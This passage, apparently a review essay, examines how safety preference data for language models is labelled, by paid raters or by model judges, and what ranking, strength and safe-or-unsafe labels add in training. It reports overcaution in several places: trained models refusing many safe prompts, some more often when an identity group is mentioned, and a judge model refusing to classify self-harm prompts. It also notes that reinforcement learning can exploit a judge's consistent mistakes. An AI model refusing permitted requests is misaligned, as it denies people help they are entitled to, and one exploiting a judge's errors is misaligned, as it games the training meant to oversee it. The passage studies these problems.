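Hourly pay doesn't help much if managers set a quota. Sama's workers had a monthly salary, but they also earned commission for speed and accuracy. A junior worker who met every target took home up to $1.44 an hour, compared with $1.32 without the commission, according to the figures in Perrigo's report. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, which Sama said also covered infrastructure, benefits and the salaries of team leaders and quality checkers. OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health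 support. A developer that leaves these matters to a contractor could at least require minimum pay, maximum workloads and paid time for counselling in the contract.

Bonuses for accuracy have another drawback when raters rank harm. If "accurate" means matching the researchers, raters earn more by predicting the researchers' opinion than by reporting their own. Paying raters for their time and checking quality only on questions with a clear answer would avoid that incentive.

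## What rankings add when a model is trained on them

Detailed labels cost more and can make raters read disturbing text more closely, so developers need to know whether the extra detail makes the finished model safer. A clean test would keep the prompts, answers, raters and training method the same and change only the form of the label, but most of the main experiments changed something else too. The experiments also tested different kinds of detail (longer rankings, the strength of a preference, a line between safe and unsafe answers, and separate orders for harm and helpfulness), so evidence for one kind isn't evidence for the others.

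### Longer rankings

In 2024, Song, Yu and colleagues presented *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* at the AI conference AAAI. Their method, PRO, was an early attempt to train on whole rankings. It trains the language model directly, without reinforcement learning, by applying the Plackett–Luce formula one step at a time from the top of the ranking. It also trains the model to imitate the top answer, which keeps the text fluent.

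The researchers started with Anthropic's pairs and a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. To get rankings of three, they added an answer from either Alpaca, a fairly weak model, or ChatGPT. Raters had chosen between the original two answers, but a reward model ordered the longer lists, because sorting them by hand would have cost too much. A different reward model then scored the trained models. On Anthropic's harmlessness prompts, the scores out of 100 were:

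| Training method | Original pairs | Pairs plus an Alpaca answer | Pairs plus a ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the top answer only | 56.0 | 59.2 | 67.9 |
| DPO | 54.4 | 63.9 | 67.8 |
| PRO | 63.0 | 62.6 | 73.1 |

PRO did best with the ChatGPT answers, but most of the improvement seems to come from learning from better answers. Imitating the top answer ignores the order of the others, yet that method gained 12 points from the ChatGPT answers, compared with 10 for PRO. An extra Alpaca answer didn't improve PRO's harmlessness score.

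Song and colleagues also tested whether the lower part of the ranking helped by removing every step after the first. In a ranking of three, this discards only the comparison between second and third place. The overall score, which includes helpfulness, fell by 0.6 points with the Alpaca answers and 0.2 with the ChatGPT ones. The harmlessness score rose by 0.3 with the Alpaca answers and fell by 0.4 with the ChatGPT ones. These differences are too small to show that the lower comparison helped.

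Rankings of up to five answers generally improved the overall score further, though this again depended on which answers the researchers added. More ChatGPT answers kept helping, while a second or third Alpaca answer added little. One Alpaca answer plus one from Curie, a weaker model, worked better than two from Alpaca. The researchers think varied bad examples help a model learn what to avoid. If so, a developer who can pay for a few more answers should probably get them from different models.

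Reward-model scores may also overstate the differences people would notice. Three people compared answers from a PRO model trained on pairs with the answers that Anthropic's raters had preferred. PRO won 20% of the harmlessness comparisons, tied 55% and lost 25%. GPT-4 judged the same samples and preferred PRO's answer in 60% of them.

*LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of training on rankings more systematically. The researchers generated eight answers to each prompt and had a reward model rank them. Training on whole lists with the Plackett–Luce formula did no better than splitting each list into pairs. On Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, a model judge preferred the list-trained model's answers to the dataset's own 43.3% of the time, and the pair-trained model's 44.8% of the time. The researchers' own method, LiPO-λ, reached 47.9%.

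LiPO-λ also uses pairs but weights them differently. A pair counts for more if the two answers have very different quality labels, or if swapping them would change the top of the list. When the differences in labels are equal, the pair in first and second place gets about five times the weight of the pair in third and fourth. For the four answers about poisoning the neighbour's dog, training would concentrate on whether a guided refusal beats a bare one, and would give much less weight to the comparison between the vague and detailed harmful answers. This weighting suits a model that already refuses reliably better than one that still gives harmful answers.

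In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, training on ranked lists of more than two summaries improved most of the methods, including DPO, which treats every pair equally. But a list of eight contains 28 pairs, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the ranking and how much came from having more comparisons.

One of the LiPO experiments did use human rankings. The researchers trained on 2,600 prompts from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations. People had ranked three answers to each prompt. LiPO-λ scored 27.1%, training on pairs 25.5% and Plackett–Luce 23.5%. The validation set had only 155 prompts, so LiPO-λ's lead over pairs amounts to two or three prompts and could easily be chance.

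The other evidence for LiPO-λ is stronger. Human raters chose its answers as the best of three in 27% of helpfulness comparisons, against 20% for each rival, and its lead on summaries was larger. None of this evidence concerns harm, because Liu and colleagues used only the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data. PRO covered harmlessness, but a reward model ranked the answers. Neither project shows what human rankings of several answers by harmfulness would add.

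### Strength of preference

Meta tested whether its graded choices improved a reward model for helpfulness. It compared training without a margin to training with a small margin (up to 1 for "significantly better") and a large one (up to 3). According to *Llama 2*, the model matched the rater's choice in 62.5% of test pairs without a margin, 63.0% with the small margin and 62.9% with the large one.

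The gain was larger when raters had a strong preference. With the large margin, accuracy on "significantly better" pairs rose from 79.1% to 80.7%, but accuracy on the closest pairs fell slightly. The margin also pushed scores towards the extremes, and Meta's researchers warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes. They didn't report the same test for the safety reward model, or train chat models with and without the margin. An overall gain of half a percentage point is a weak reason to ask raters how strong their preferences are, and Meta's later decision to drop the margin is not surprising.

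*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), a study by the chip company Nvidia, suggests that the strengths may help more if a developer uses them differently. The researchers collected about 7,100 pairs with three degrees of preference and trained reward models in three ways: ignoring strength, using it as a margin, and multiplying the loss by it. The last method, which they call scaling, counts a "much better" pair three times as much as a "slightly better" one, though that ratio is arbitrary.

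RewardBench, a test of reward models with 2,985 comparisons, gave these results:

| Use of strength | Overall accuracy | Safety accuracy | Safety accuracy after first training on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 91.5% | 90.5% | 93.7% |
| Margin | 91.5% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| Scaling | 92.7% | 93.2% | 94.3% |

Strength has a large advantage in the first safety column, but most of that advantage disappears in the second, where the researchers had first trained the model to predict raters' helpfulness scores for single answers. The safety test also compares a refusal with an answer that complies with an unsafe request. A safe-or-unsafe label would already separate those two, so the test can't show whether strength helps a reward model order two harmful answers. The training data had no unsafe content, so the raters had never graded a difference in harm.

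The gain from scaling didn't clearly carry over to a finished model. When Wang and colleagues added the three ways of using strength to DPO, the resulting models scored between 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, with a margin of error of nearly 3 points. The choice of training algorithm mattered far more. With the same reward model, a model trained with one reinforcement learning algorithm scored 58.6 and a model trained with another scored 85.0.

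Other kinds of detail had mixed results in this project. A reward model trained on ratings alone did about as well as one trained on comparisons with scaling (93.0% against 92.7%), and using both raised accuracy to 93.7%. The two formats seem to contain somewhat different information, since when raters gave two answers the same helpfulness score, they still preferred one overall in 45.5% of cases. Raters' written reasons were less useful. Models trained to write out a comparison before choosing reached 88.1%, while similar models trained only on the choice reached 90.0%.

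The researchers also cleaned their labels in a way that would be risky for harm data. They kept the three most similar judgements of each pair, then removed pairs on which those three still disagreed widely or averaged out to no preference. Selecting labels for agreement was bound to raise weighted kappa, which went from 0.49 to 0.88. This cleaning should remove many mistakes, but on harm data it would also remove many of the pairs on which people's values differ. A developer would then know less about the cases that most need a decision.

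### A line between safe and unsafe

Meta came closest to a clean test when it added safe-or-unsafe labels to the training of its safety reward model. The model learned from the same comparisons with and without an extra loss term for the labels:

| Measure | Comparisons only | Comparisons and safety labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correct order, one safe and one unsafe answer | 93.0% | 94.3% |
| Correct order, both safe | 56.0% | 56.9% |
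| Correct order, both unsafe | 59.5% | 59.9% |
| Unsafe answers caught | 73.0% | 90.4% |

The labels barely improved the model's ability to order answers but greatly improved its ability to catch unsafe ones. Part of the second gain probably comes from a shift in scores relative to zero, since Meta counted an answer as caught if it scored below zero, and training on comparisons alone doesn't determine which answers do. Moving the cut-off might have caught more unsafe answers without any new labels, but with more false alarms. *Llama 2* doesn't give the false alarm rates for this test, so it is hard to say how much the model learned. The labels are still useful to a developer who needs a fixed cut-off.

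The table also shows that the reward model learned little from comparisons between answers with the same label. It got only 57% to 60% of these pairs right, probably in part because raters often disagree about them.

### When the chosen answer is also harmful

The lack of a line can do more damage when a developer trains a model to imitate the chosen answers. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 conversations that Anthropic's raters had marked as the less harmful of two:

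- 11.8% were acceptable, because the assistant refused or explained why the request was harmful.
- 44.5% were unhelpful. The assistant produced nonsense, repeated the question or failed to understand it.
- 43.7% were harmful, and had won only because the alternative was worse.

The researchers read the conversations themselves, one person per conversation, so the exact shares are uncertain. But even with a large error, acceptable answers would still be a minority.

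How much this matters depends on the training method. A reward model only needs to learn which of two answers is less harmful, so it can learn from a pair of harmful answers. DPO also uses the difference between two answers. Imitation, however, makes the chosen answer more likely regardless of the alternative. If the chosen answer to the request about the dog is the vague one, a model that imitates it learns to agree to help.

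PRO provides some indirect evidence of this. When Song and colleagues removed the imitation step from training on Anthropic's original pairs, the harmlessness score rose from 63.0 to 67.2, while all three helpfulness scores fell. With rankings that included a ChatGPT answer, removing the step made almost no difference to harmlessness. These results would make sense if many of the original top answers were harmful or broken and the ChatGPT ones were better. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a reward model did the scoring and may have missed a decline in text quality.

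Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small, older models on Anthropic's data to see what they would learn. The models first imitated the chosen answers and then went through DPO. The researchers measured refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry":

| Model | Refused unsafe prompts: helpfulness data only / full data | Refused safe prompts: helpfulness data only / full data |
|---|---|---|
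| GPT-2 large | 0.1% / 61% | 0.1% / 34% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.4% / 44% | 0.1% / 16% |
| OPT 2.7B | 1.0% / 63% | 0.1% / 26% |

Training on the harmlessness data clearly made the models refuse more unsafe requests, even though many of the chosen answers were harmful. It also made them refuse many safe requests. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the answers from the GPT-2 model trained on the full data, often when the model said it didn't understand the question. The researchers attribute this to the many chosen answers in which the assistant had simply failed.

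The same model also refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans but only 30% of those that mentioned young people. Words for some groups, such as Muslims and Jews, were more common in the harmlessness data than in the helpfulness data, and the models may have learned to treat those words as a sign of harm. When the researchers removed every training prompt that contained one of 50 identity terms, the GPT-2 model's refusal rate fell from 34% to 23% on safe prompts, but also from 61% to 49% on unsafe ones. Pythia's refusal rate on safe prompts hardly changed.

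This experiment tests the effect of adding the harmlessness data as a whole. Isolating the effect of harmful winners would require training one model on all the pairs and another only on pairs with an acceptable winner. Longer rankings wouldn't fix the unequal mix of topics. They could help with the broken and harmful winners if each set included a good refusal, but a developer would still need verdicts to find the sets where every answer was bad. With verdicts, the developer could train a reward model on all the comparisons and have the language model imitate only the safe answers.

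### Separate orders for harm and helpfulness

Dai and colleagues used binary safety labels and separate rankings for harmfulness and helpfulness to train Alpaca-7B in three rounds. In each round, raters judged new answers from the latest model. From the second round on, the researchers also added prompts that had exposed the model's weaknesses. Human evaluators found that the model became more helpful and less harmful. The method also balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than a method that gave them fixed weights.

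These results support the method as a whole but don't show which part of it produced them. The comparison with fixed weights tests the training algorithm and provides little evidence about the labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that the method gives no formal assurance about how likely the trained model is to meet its limit on harm.

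*PKU-SafeRLHF* comes closer to testing separate rankings for harm and helpfulness. For the same pairs of answers, the researchers collected both separate rankings and a single ranking in which raters weighed harm against helpfulness themselves. They trained the same three models on each kind of data and on the older BeaverTails data, which has separate rankings. The table gives the share of comparisons in which a trained model's answer was judged less harmful than the untrained version's.

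| Starting model | BeaverTails, separate orders | New data, one order | New data, separate orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | 83.7% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca2 | 63.8% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca3 | 77.1% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Separate orders gave better results for all three models, though the difference was tiny for Alpaca1. For the other two, the share of comparisons that the trained model failed to win fell by nearly half. Helpfulness also rose, from 81–84% to 87–88%, so the gain in safety didn't come from refusing everything.

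However, the researchers changed the training algorithm along with the labels. They used ordinary RLHF for the single ranking and the method from Dai's team, with its verdicts and shifting weight on harm, for the separate rankings. The change of algorithm could plausibly account for a difference of 5 or 6 points, given how much such a change mattered in Nvidia's experiments.

It isn't even clear that the harm ordering affected the cost model. The formula *PKU-SafeRLHF* gives for the model contains only the two verdict terms, not the term that compares answers. Elsewhere the paper says the model was trained on comparisons, so the formula may be incomplete. If the formula is correct, the model learned only from safe-or-unsafe verdicts. Training the same model with and without the comparison term would show whether the ordering makes a difference.

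The dataset mattered more than the number of orders. With separate orders in both cases, Alpaca2 won 94.0% of comparisons after training on the new data but only 63.8% after training on BeaverTails. One likely reason is that the original Alpaca wrote all the answers in BeaverTails, while the new data included answers from Alpaca2 and Alpaca3. A developer with a limited budget might therefore gain more from new judgements of its current model's answers than from a second order for old answers.

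### Grading harm instead of rewarding refusal

OpenAI's safe-completion training grades each answer on its own, so it needs no ranking. Yuan and colleagues multiply a safety score by a helpfulness score, both produced by models. Clear or severe violations get a safety score of 0, and minor or borderline ones get a score between 0 and 1.

Intermediate safety scores let training favour the less harmful answer even when every answer is unsafe. Suppose the vague answer about the dog gets 0.3 for safety, the detailed one gets 0, and both get 0.5 for helpfulness. Multiplying the two scores gives rewards of 0.15 and 0, so training favours the vague answer. If the safety score could only be 0 or 1, both answers would get a reward of 0 and training would favour neither.

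However, multiplying the two scores can reward a violation more than a refusal. A very useful answer with a minor violation might score 0.7 for safety and 0.95 for helpfulness, which gives 0.67. The constructive refusal in the earlier example scored 0.6, so training would favour the violation. A developer could prevent this by giving every violation a much lower safety score, but that would make the scores more like binary labels.

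OpenAI also had a model grade answers from the safe-completion model and its refusal-trained counterpart, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users and four answers to each. The safe-completion model gave fewer unsafe answers when the user's intention was unclear, and about as many when it was plainly good or bad. On malicious prompts, its safe answers scored over a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. It did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with illicit behaviour, though the researchers think the additional failures were mostly mild. This pattern is consistent with the drawback of multiplying the scores, but it doesn't prove that multiplication was the cause.

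When the safe-completion model did fail, its answers tended to be less harmful. In a separate test of 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of the unsafe answers from GPT-5, which had safe-completion training, carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% for the refusal-trained o3. The two models differ in many other ways, however, and these percentages can mislead because they also fall when a model produces more mild failures. If a model has 10 serious failures and 10 mild ones, 50% of its failures are serious. Adding 20 mild failures would cut that share to 25%, but the number of serious failures would stay the same.

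Human reviewers' ratings avoid this problem because they cover all the answers. In the comparison where only the safety training differed, the reviewers rated a third fewer answers as clearly unsafe after safe-completion training. This is good evidence that the method as a whole reduces serious failures.

The result may not be due to grading harm, because the new method also rewarded useful alternatives and started from examples that taught the model to choose between a direct answer, a limited answer and a refusal with suggestions. *ALTSTEER* (2026) places the method in a wider shift from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives, which developers could pursue without grading harm. To find out what the grades add, OpenAI would have to keep the examples and the helpfulness reward but replace the graded safety score with a yes-or-no one.

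## Using AI models to judge harm alongside or instead of people

In OpenAI's safe-completion training, a model gave the safety scores instead of human raters. A model can also help raters by suggesting labels or checking the ones they have given. A person then still reads every answer, so most of the savings come from replacing the rater.

### Models that advise and check

After BeaverTails, the same Peking University team used a model to advise raters and check their labels in its next dataset. The team had found that raters' labels varied a lot even after extensive training, and that the people checking the labels had become the main bottleneck. Hiring more checkers would have meant more work for the researchers, who had to stay in frequent contact with each one.

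For *PKU-SafeRLHF*, GPT-4 therefore read each question and answer first and gave the rater a suggested label with its reasons. The rater made the final decision. GPT-4 then inspected 20% of the labels and sent a batch back if fewer than 80% of them passed. A human quality team sampled 10% of what remained and researchers sampled another 5–10%, both with a pass mark of 85%. The paper reports how often each party agreed with the others:

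| | Raters | Quality team | Project manager | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.3% | 84.1% | 83.7% | 86.2% |
| Raters | – | 85.1% | 84.9% | 83.8% |
| Quality team | – | – | 86.1% | 85.6% |
| Project manager | – | – | – | 88.2% |

GPT-4 agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did. The paper reports this agreement as raw percentages and doesn't say which labels they cover. If they cover safe-or-unsafe verdicts, and about half the answers were unsafe, the percentages correspond to kappas between 0.65 and 0.76.

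Agreement between a rater and a model is weaker evidence that their verdicts are right if the rater has seen the model's suggestion first. Suppose each gives the right verdict 85% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Working separately, they agree on about 75% of answers (0.85² + 0.15²). If the rater accepts half of the model's suggestions without thinking, agreement rises to 87%, but the rater is still right only 85% of the time.

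People seem to rely on a model's suggestions when they label text. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label excerpts from community conversations by theme, some with a model's suggestions and some without. Those who saw suggestions largely adopted them. They were no faster but felt more confident. The model also scored better when the researchers tested it against labels that its suggestions had influenced. The task did not involve harm, but it was similarly subjective.

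The *PKU-SafeRLHF* figures don't suggest that raters copied GPT-4 wholesale, since GPT-4 and the raters had the lowest agreement in the table. The inspection rule could still discourage raters from correcting GPT-4. If GPT-4 were wrong about 25% of a difficult batch and the raters fixed every error, only 75% of their labels would match GPT-4's, and the batch could fail inspection. A developer can measure how much the suggestions influence raters by hiding them on a random sample of answers and comparing those labels with the rest.

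### Replacing raters with written principles

Anthropic's constitutional method needs no human judgements of harm for training. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues started with a model that they had trained only to be helpful, and proceeded as follows:

1. The model answers prompts from red teaming, often harmfully.
2. The model critiques its own answer according to a principle picked at random from a short list, then rewrites the answer. This step repeats with other principles.
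3. The researchers train a language model to imitate the final rewrites.
4. This new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt.
5. A model judge sees both answers and one principle, and chooses the better answer as if it were taking a multiple-choice test.
6. The researchers combine these choices with human choices about helpfulness, train a reward model on them, and carry out reinforcement learning as usual.

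In one example, the model first recommended an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi. In its critique, it described this as an invasion of privacy and possibly illegal, and in its rewrite it advised against breaking in.

People still wrote the red-teaming prompts, judged helpfulness and compared the finished models. They preferred the constitutional model to older models trained on human harm labels, although their instructions to penalise evasive answers put those older models at a disadvantage.

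The researchers also tested whether models could identify the better of two answers in 438 pairs, many of them about subtle questions of harm. The largest models were nearly as accurate as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels, especially when they reasoned before choosing. But the researchers had written and ranked the pairs themselves, so the test measured agreement with Anthropic's staff.

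The constitution had about ten principles, which the researchers chose in a "fairly ad hoc" way. They thought a wider group should write such principles in future.

### Turning yes-or-no questions into a ranking

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) objected that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the AI judge to decide what harm is. They saw a similar problem with human raters at OpenAI, whose vague instructions left them to rely on their own assumptions. When these raters ranked answers to users who mentioned self-harm, some favoured answers that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped anyone in another country. Fixing this would have meant relabelling the data or collecting new data.

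OpenAI's alternative asks a model judge to estimate the probability that each of several narrow statements about an answer is true, such as that it contains a short apology, refuses, criticises the user or provides what the user asked for. Written rules then sort answers into classes, such as ideal, less good and unacceptable, according to whether the prompt calls for a firm refusal, a sympathetic refusal or help. For a request to poison the neighbour's dog, a brief, polite refusal would rank above a scolding one, and both would rank above an answer that helped.

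The rules supplement an ordinary reward model for helpfulness:

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Each p is a probability from the judge and each w is a weight. The researchers set the weights using sets of four model-written answers whose correct order the rules determine. The loss for each pair is

loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of worse answer − total reward of better answer)

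Suppose the helpfulness model gives the detailed harmful answer 3 and the refusal 1. Without the rules, the loss is 3. If the rules add 2 to the refusal and subtract 2 from the harmful answer, the refusal scores 3, the harmful answer scores 1, and the loss is zero. Training stops increasing the weights once the better answer leads by at least 1, so the rules override the helpfulness score only as much as necessary.

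Researchers labelled just 518 answers and used them to refine the judge's instructions. The largest judge answered 94% of the narrow questions correctly on these same answers, so the figure may overstate its accuracy. The smallest judge answered 44% correctly.

For comparison, experienced raters scored four answers to each of roughly 6,700 prompts from 1 to 7. Researchers on the team then reviewed answers from the finished models without knowing which model had written them:

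| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Safe prompts not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

Mu and colleagues emphasise F1, which balances the first two columns. A model with no safety training scores higher on F1 than one that gave no unsafe answers, so F1 is a poor guide for a developer who considers a harmful answer worse than an unnecessary refusal. Human data produced the safest model in the table, and the rules produced a better compromise between safety and avoiding unnecessary refusals.

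The extra refusals may not have been the raters' fault. The first model trained on their data refused every safe test prompt, which the researchers traced to the sets of answers that the raters had collected. For safe prompts, only a third of the sets included a refusal as a bad example, so the reward model was trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones. Adding bad refusals by hand improved the model enough for it to serve as the comparison in the table. A model judge that ranked the same incomplete sets could have caused the same problem. The rules avoid it because they score every answer that the language model produces during training, including unnecessary refusals.

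### What developers report now

According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company has used rule-based rewards since it launched GPT-4, partly because human feedback can go out of date when a safety policy changes. OpenAI also warns that moving safety checks from people to models can reduce human oversight and amplify a model's biases, and recommends considering using both.

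In January 2026, Anthropic announced a new constitution for Claude, which explains how the model should behave and why. Claude uses the document to produce training data for future versions, including rankings of possible answers. The constitution covers helpfulness as well as safety and ethics, so a ranking based on all of it would combine helpfulness and harmfulness, which many earlier projects judged separately. Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude ranks answers by the whole document or by one part at a time.

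The announcement also doesn't say how many harm labels still come from people. But Anthropic was buying such work from data platforms in September, so models have not entirely replaced people. Models have also helped set the standard. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its co-authors.

### Testing model judges against people

In an early test, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024, *Annotation alignment*) asked GPT-4 to judge the same 350 conversations from the DICES data as 112 human raters. GPT-4's judgments had a correlation of 0.59 with the share of raters who had called each conversation unsafe, which was higher than the correlation for 81% of the individual raters. The newer GPT-4o did only about as well as the median rater.

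A model that resembles the average rater can still be wrong, since the dataset's safety expert often disagreed with the majority. Of the 27 conversations that the majority but not GPT-4 called unsafe, 17 contained harmless-looking advice on subjects such as health, law or relationships. Of the 21 that GPT-4 but not the majority called unsafe, 15 involved either a biased statement by the chatbot that raters didn't mind or a neutral reply to a user's biased remark. GPT-4 also couldn't predict which racial groups would find a conversation more unsafe than others did, so it could not have replaced a varied group of raters.

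More recent tests of verdicts give very different results:

- For *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), one person labelled 185 answers without seeing the judge's labels. The kappa for unsafe answers was 0.86.
- In *Chain of Risk* (2026), judges and people had a kappa of 0.74 on final answers in a sample of 80, and agreed at least as well as people did with each other.
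- In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a model and two experts agreed on 78–87% of about 90 counselling replies, but the kappas were only 0.33 to 0.39.

Given the last two kappas, chance alone would have produced roughly 65–80% agreement, so one label must have dominated the counselling sample. Differences in subject matter probably contribute too. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that models are better at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Judges also become less reliable when the attacks, models or data change, according to *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026).

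Unlike these tests, *SHARD* (Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) asked a judge which of two answers was more harmful. It tested a way to make models more useful on sensitive prompts, and used Google's Gemma 4 to compare each model's old and new answers, with ties allowed. Three people judged 50 of the pairs as a check. Gemma matched their majority judgment on 81.6% of pairs for harmlessness and 75.5% for helpfulness, which would be 40 and 37 out of 49 pairs with a clear majority.

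With so few pairs, the true figure for harmlessness could be from about 69% to 90%. More importantly, in the main results Gemma called over 90% of the harmlessness comparisons ties for every model. A judge that answered "tie" every time might have matched people almost as often. The check somewhat supports the claim that the new answers were no more harmful, but it provides very little evidence about whether Gemma can rank two harmful answers correctly.

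In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) had Llama 3.3 answer questions about each prompt and answer. Eight fixed rules turned its replies into a verdict, and the ranking of the verdicts determined which answer was better. This makes the labels easier to inspect, because anyone can trace a label back to the reply or rule that produced it. The method gives no label when two answers get the same verdict, so it would not distinguish the vague answer about the dog from the detailed one if both counted as harmful.

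Six people checked the model's descriptions of 200 prompts, but not its verdicts or preferences. The model gave no usable description for eight prompts, all among the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm. It refused or urged the user to seek help instead of classifying them. The model succeeded on 96% of all the prompts but failed on 36% of the harmful ones about self-harm, one of the most sensitive subjects.

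In 43 cases, the model also labeled a prompt as asking for step-by-step instructions when most raters disagreed, and it never made the opposite mistake. Under the rules, a request for instructions on a sensitive topic justifies a refusal, so training on these labels could make a model refuse too often.

Lyu and Rahmani then had the same model judge the answers directly, with the rules in its instructions. Its preferences contradicted the rule-based ones on 93 of 443 pairs, or 21%. A model trained on the direct judgements refused 45.6% of safe prompts that resembled unsafe ones, while a model trained on the rule-based labels refused 40.5%. Both refused about 85% of toxic prompts. The rule-based method had selected the pairs, so the comparison wasn't even, but it shows that the way a developer asks a model to judge answers can affect the finished model.

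### Who checks the judge?

There are strong practical reasons to replace human raters with AI models. In OpenAI's experiment, researchers read 518 answers, while the raters had roughly 27,000 to score. With a model, a developer who changes a rule can relabel everything at once, and far fewer people have to read disturbing text. Replacing raters may also reduce diversity of opinion less than it seems to, because many projects already select raters who agree with the researchers.

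Models make different kinds of mistakes than people do, however. A majority vote can cancel out human raters' unrelated errors, but asking the same model three times doesn't correct a mistake it makes consistently, and reinforcement learning can teach the language model being trained to exploit that mistake. Using several different judges helps only if they don't make the same mistakes.

Developers therefore still need human labels, but far fewer. If an AI judge agrees with people about 90% of the time, measuring that rate to within 3 percentage points takes about 380 comparisons. Measuring it separately for each of the 19 harm categories in *PKU-SafeRLHF* would take about 7,300, a small fraction of the dataset's 167,000. People should make these comparisons without seeing the model's suggestions, and the sample should include many pairs in which both answers are unsafe. Each person would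 then read more of the worst material, so even a small team would need the same protections as a large one.

Newer models probably follow written rules more accurately than GPT-4 did, but that doesn't determine what the rules should be. GPT-4 judged that a chatbot should condemn a user's prejudiced remark, and most of the DICES raters did not. Nobody can call either verdict a mistake until the company decides which standard to apply.
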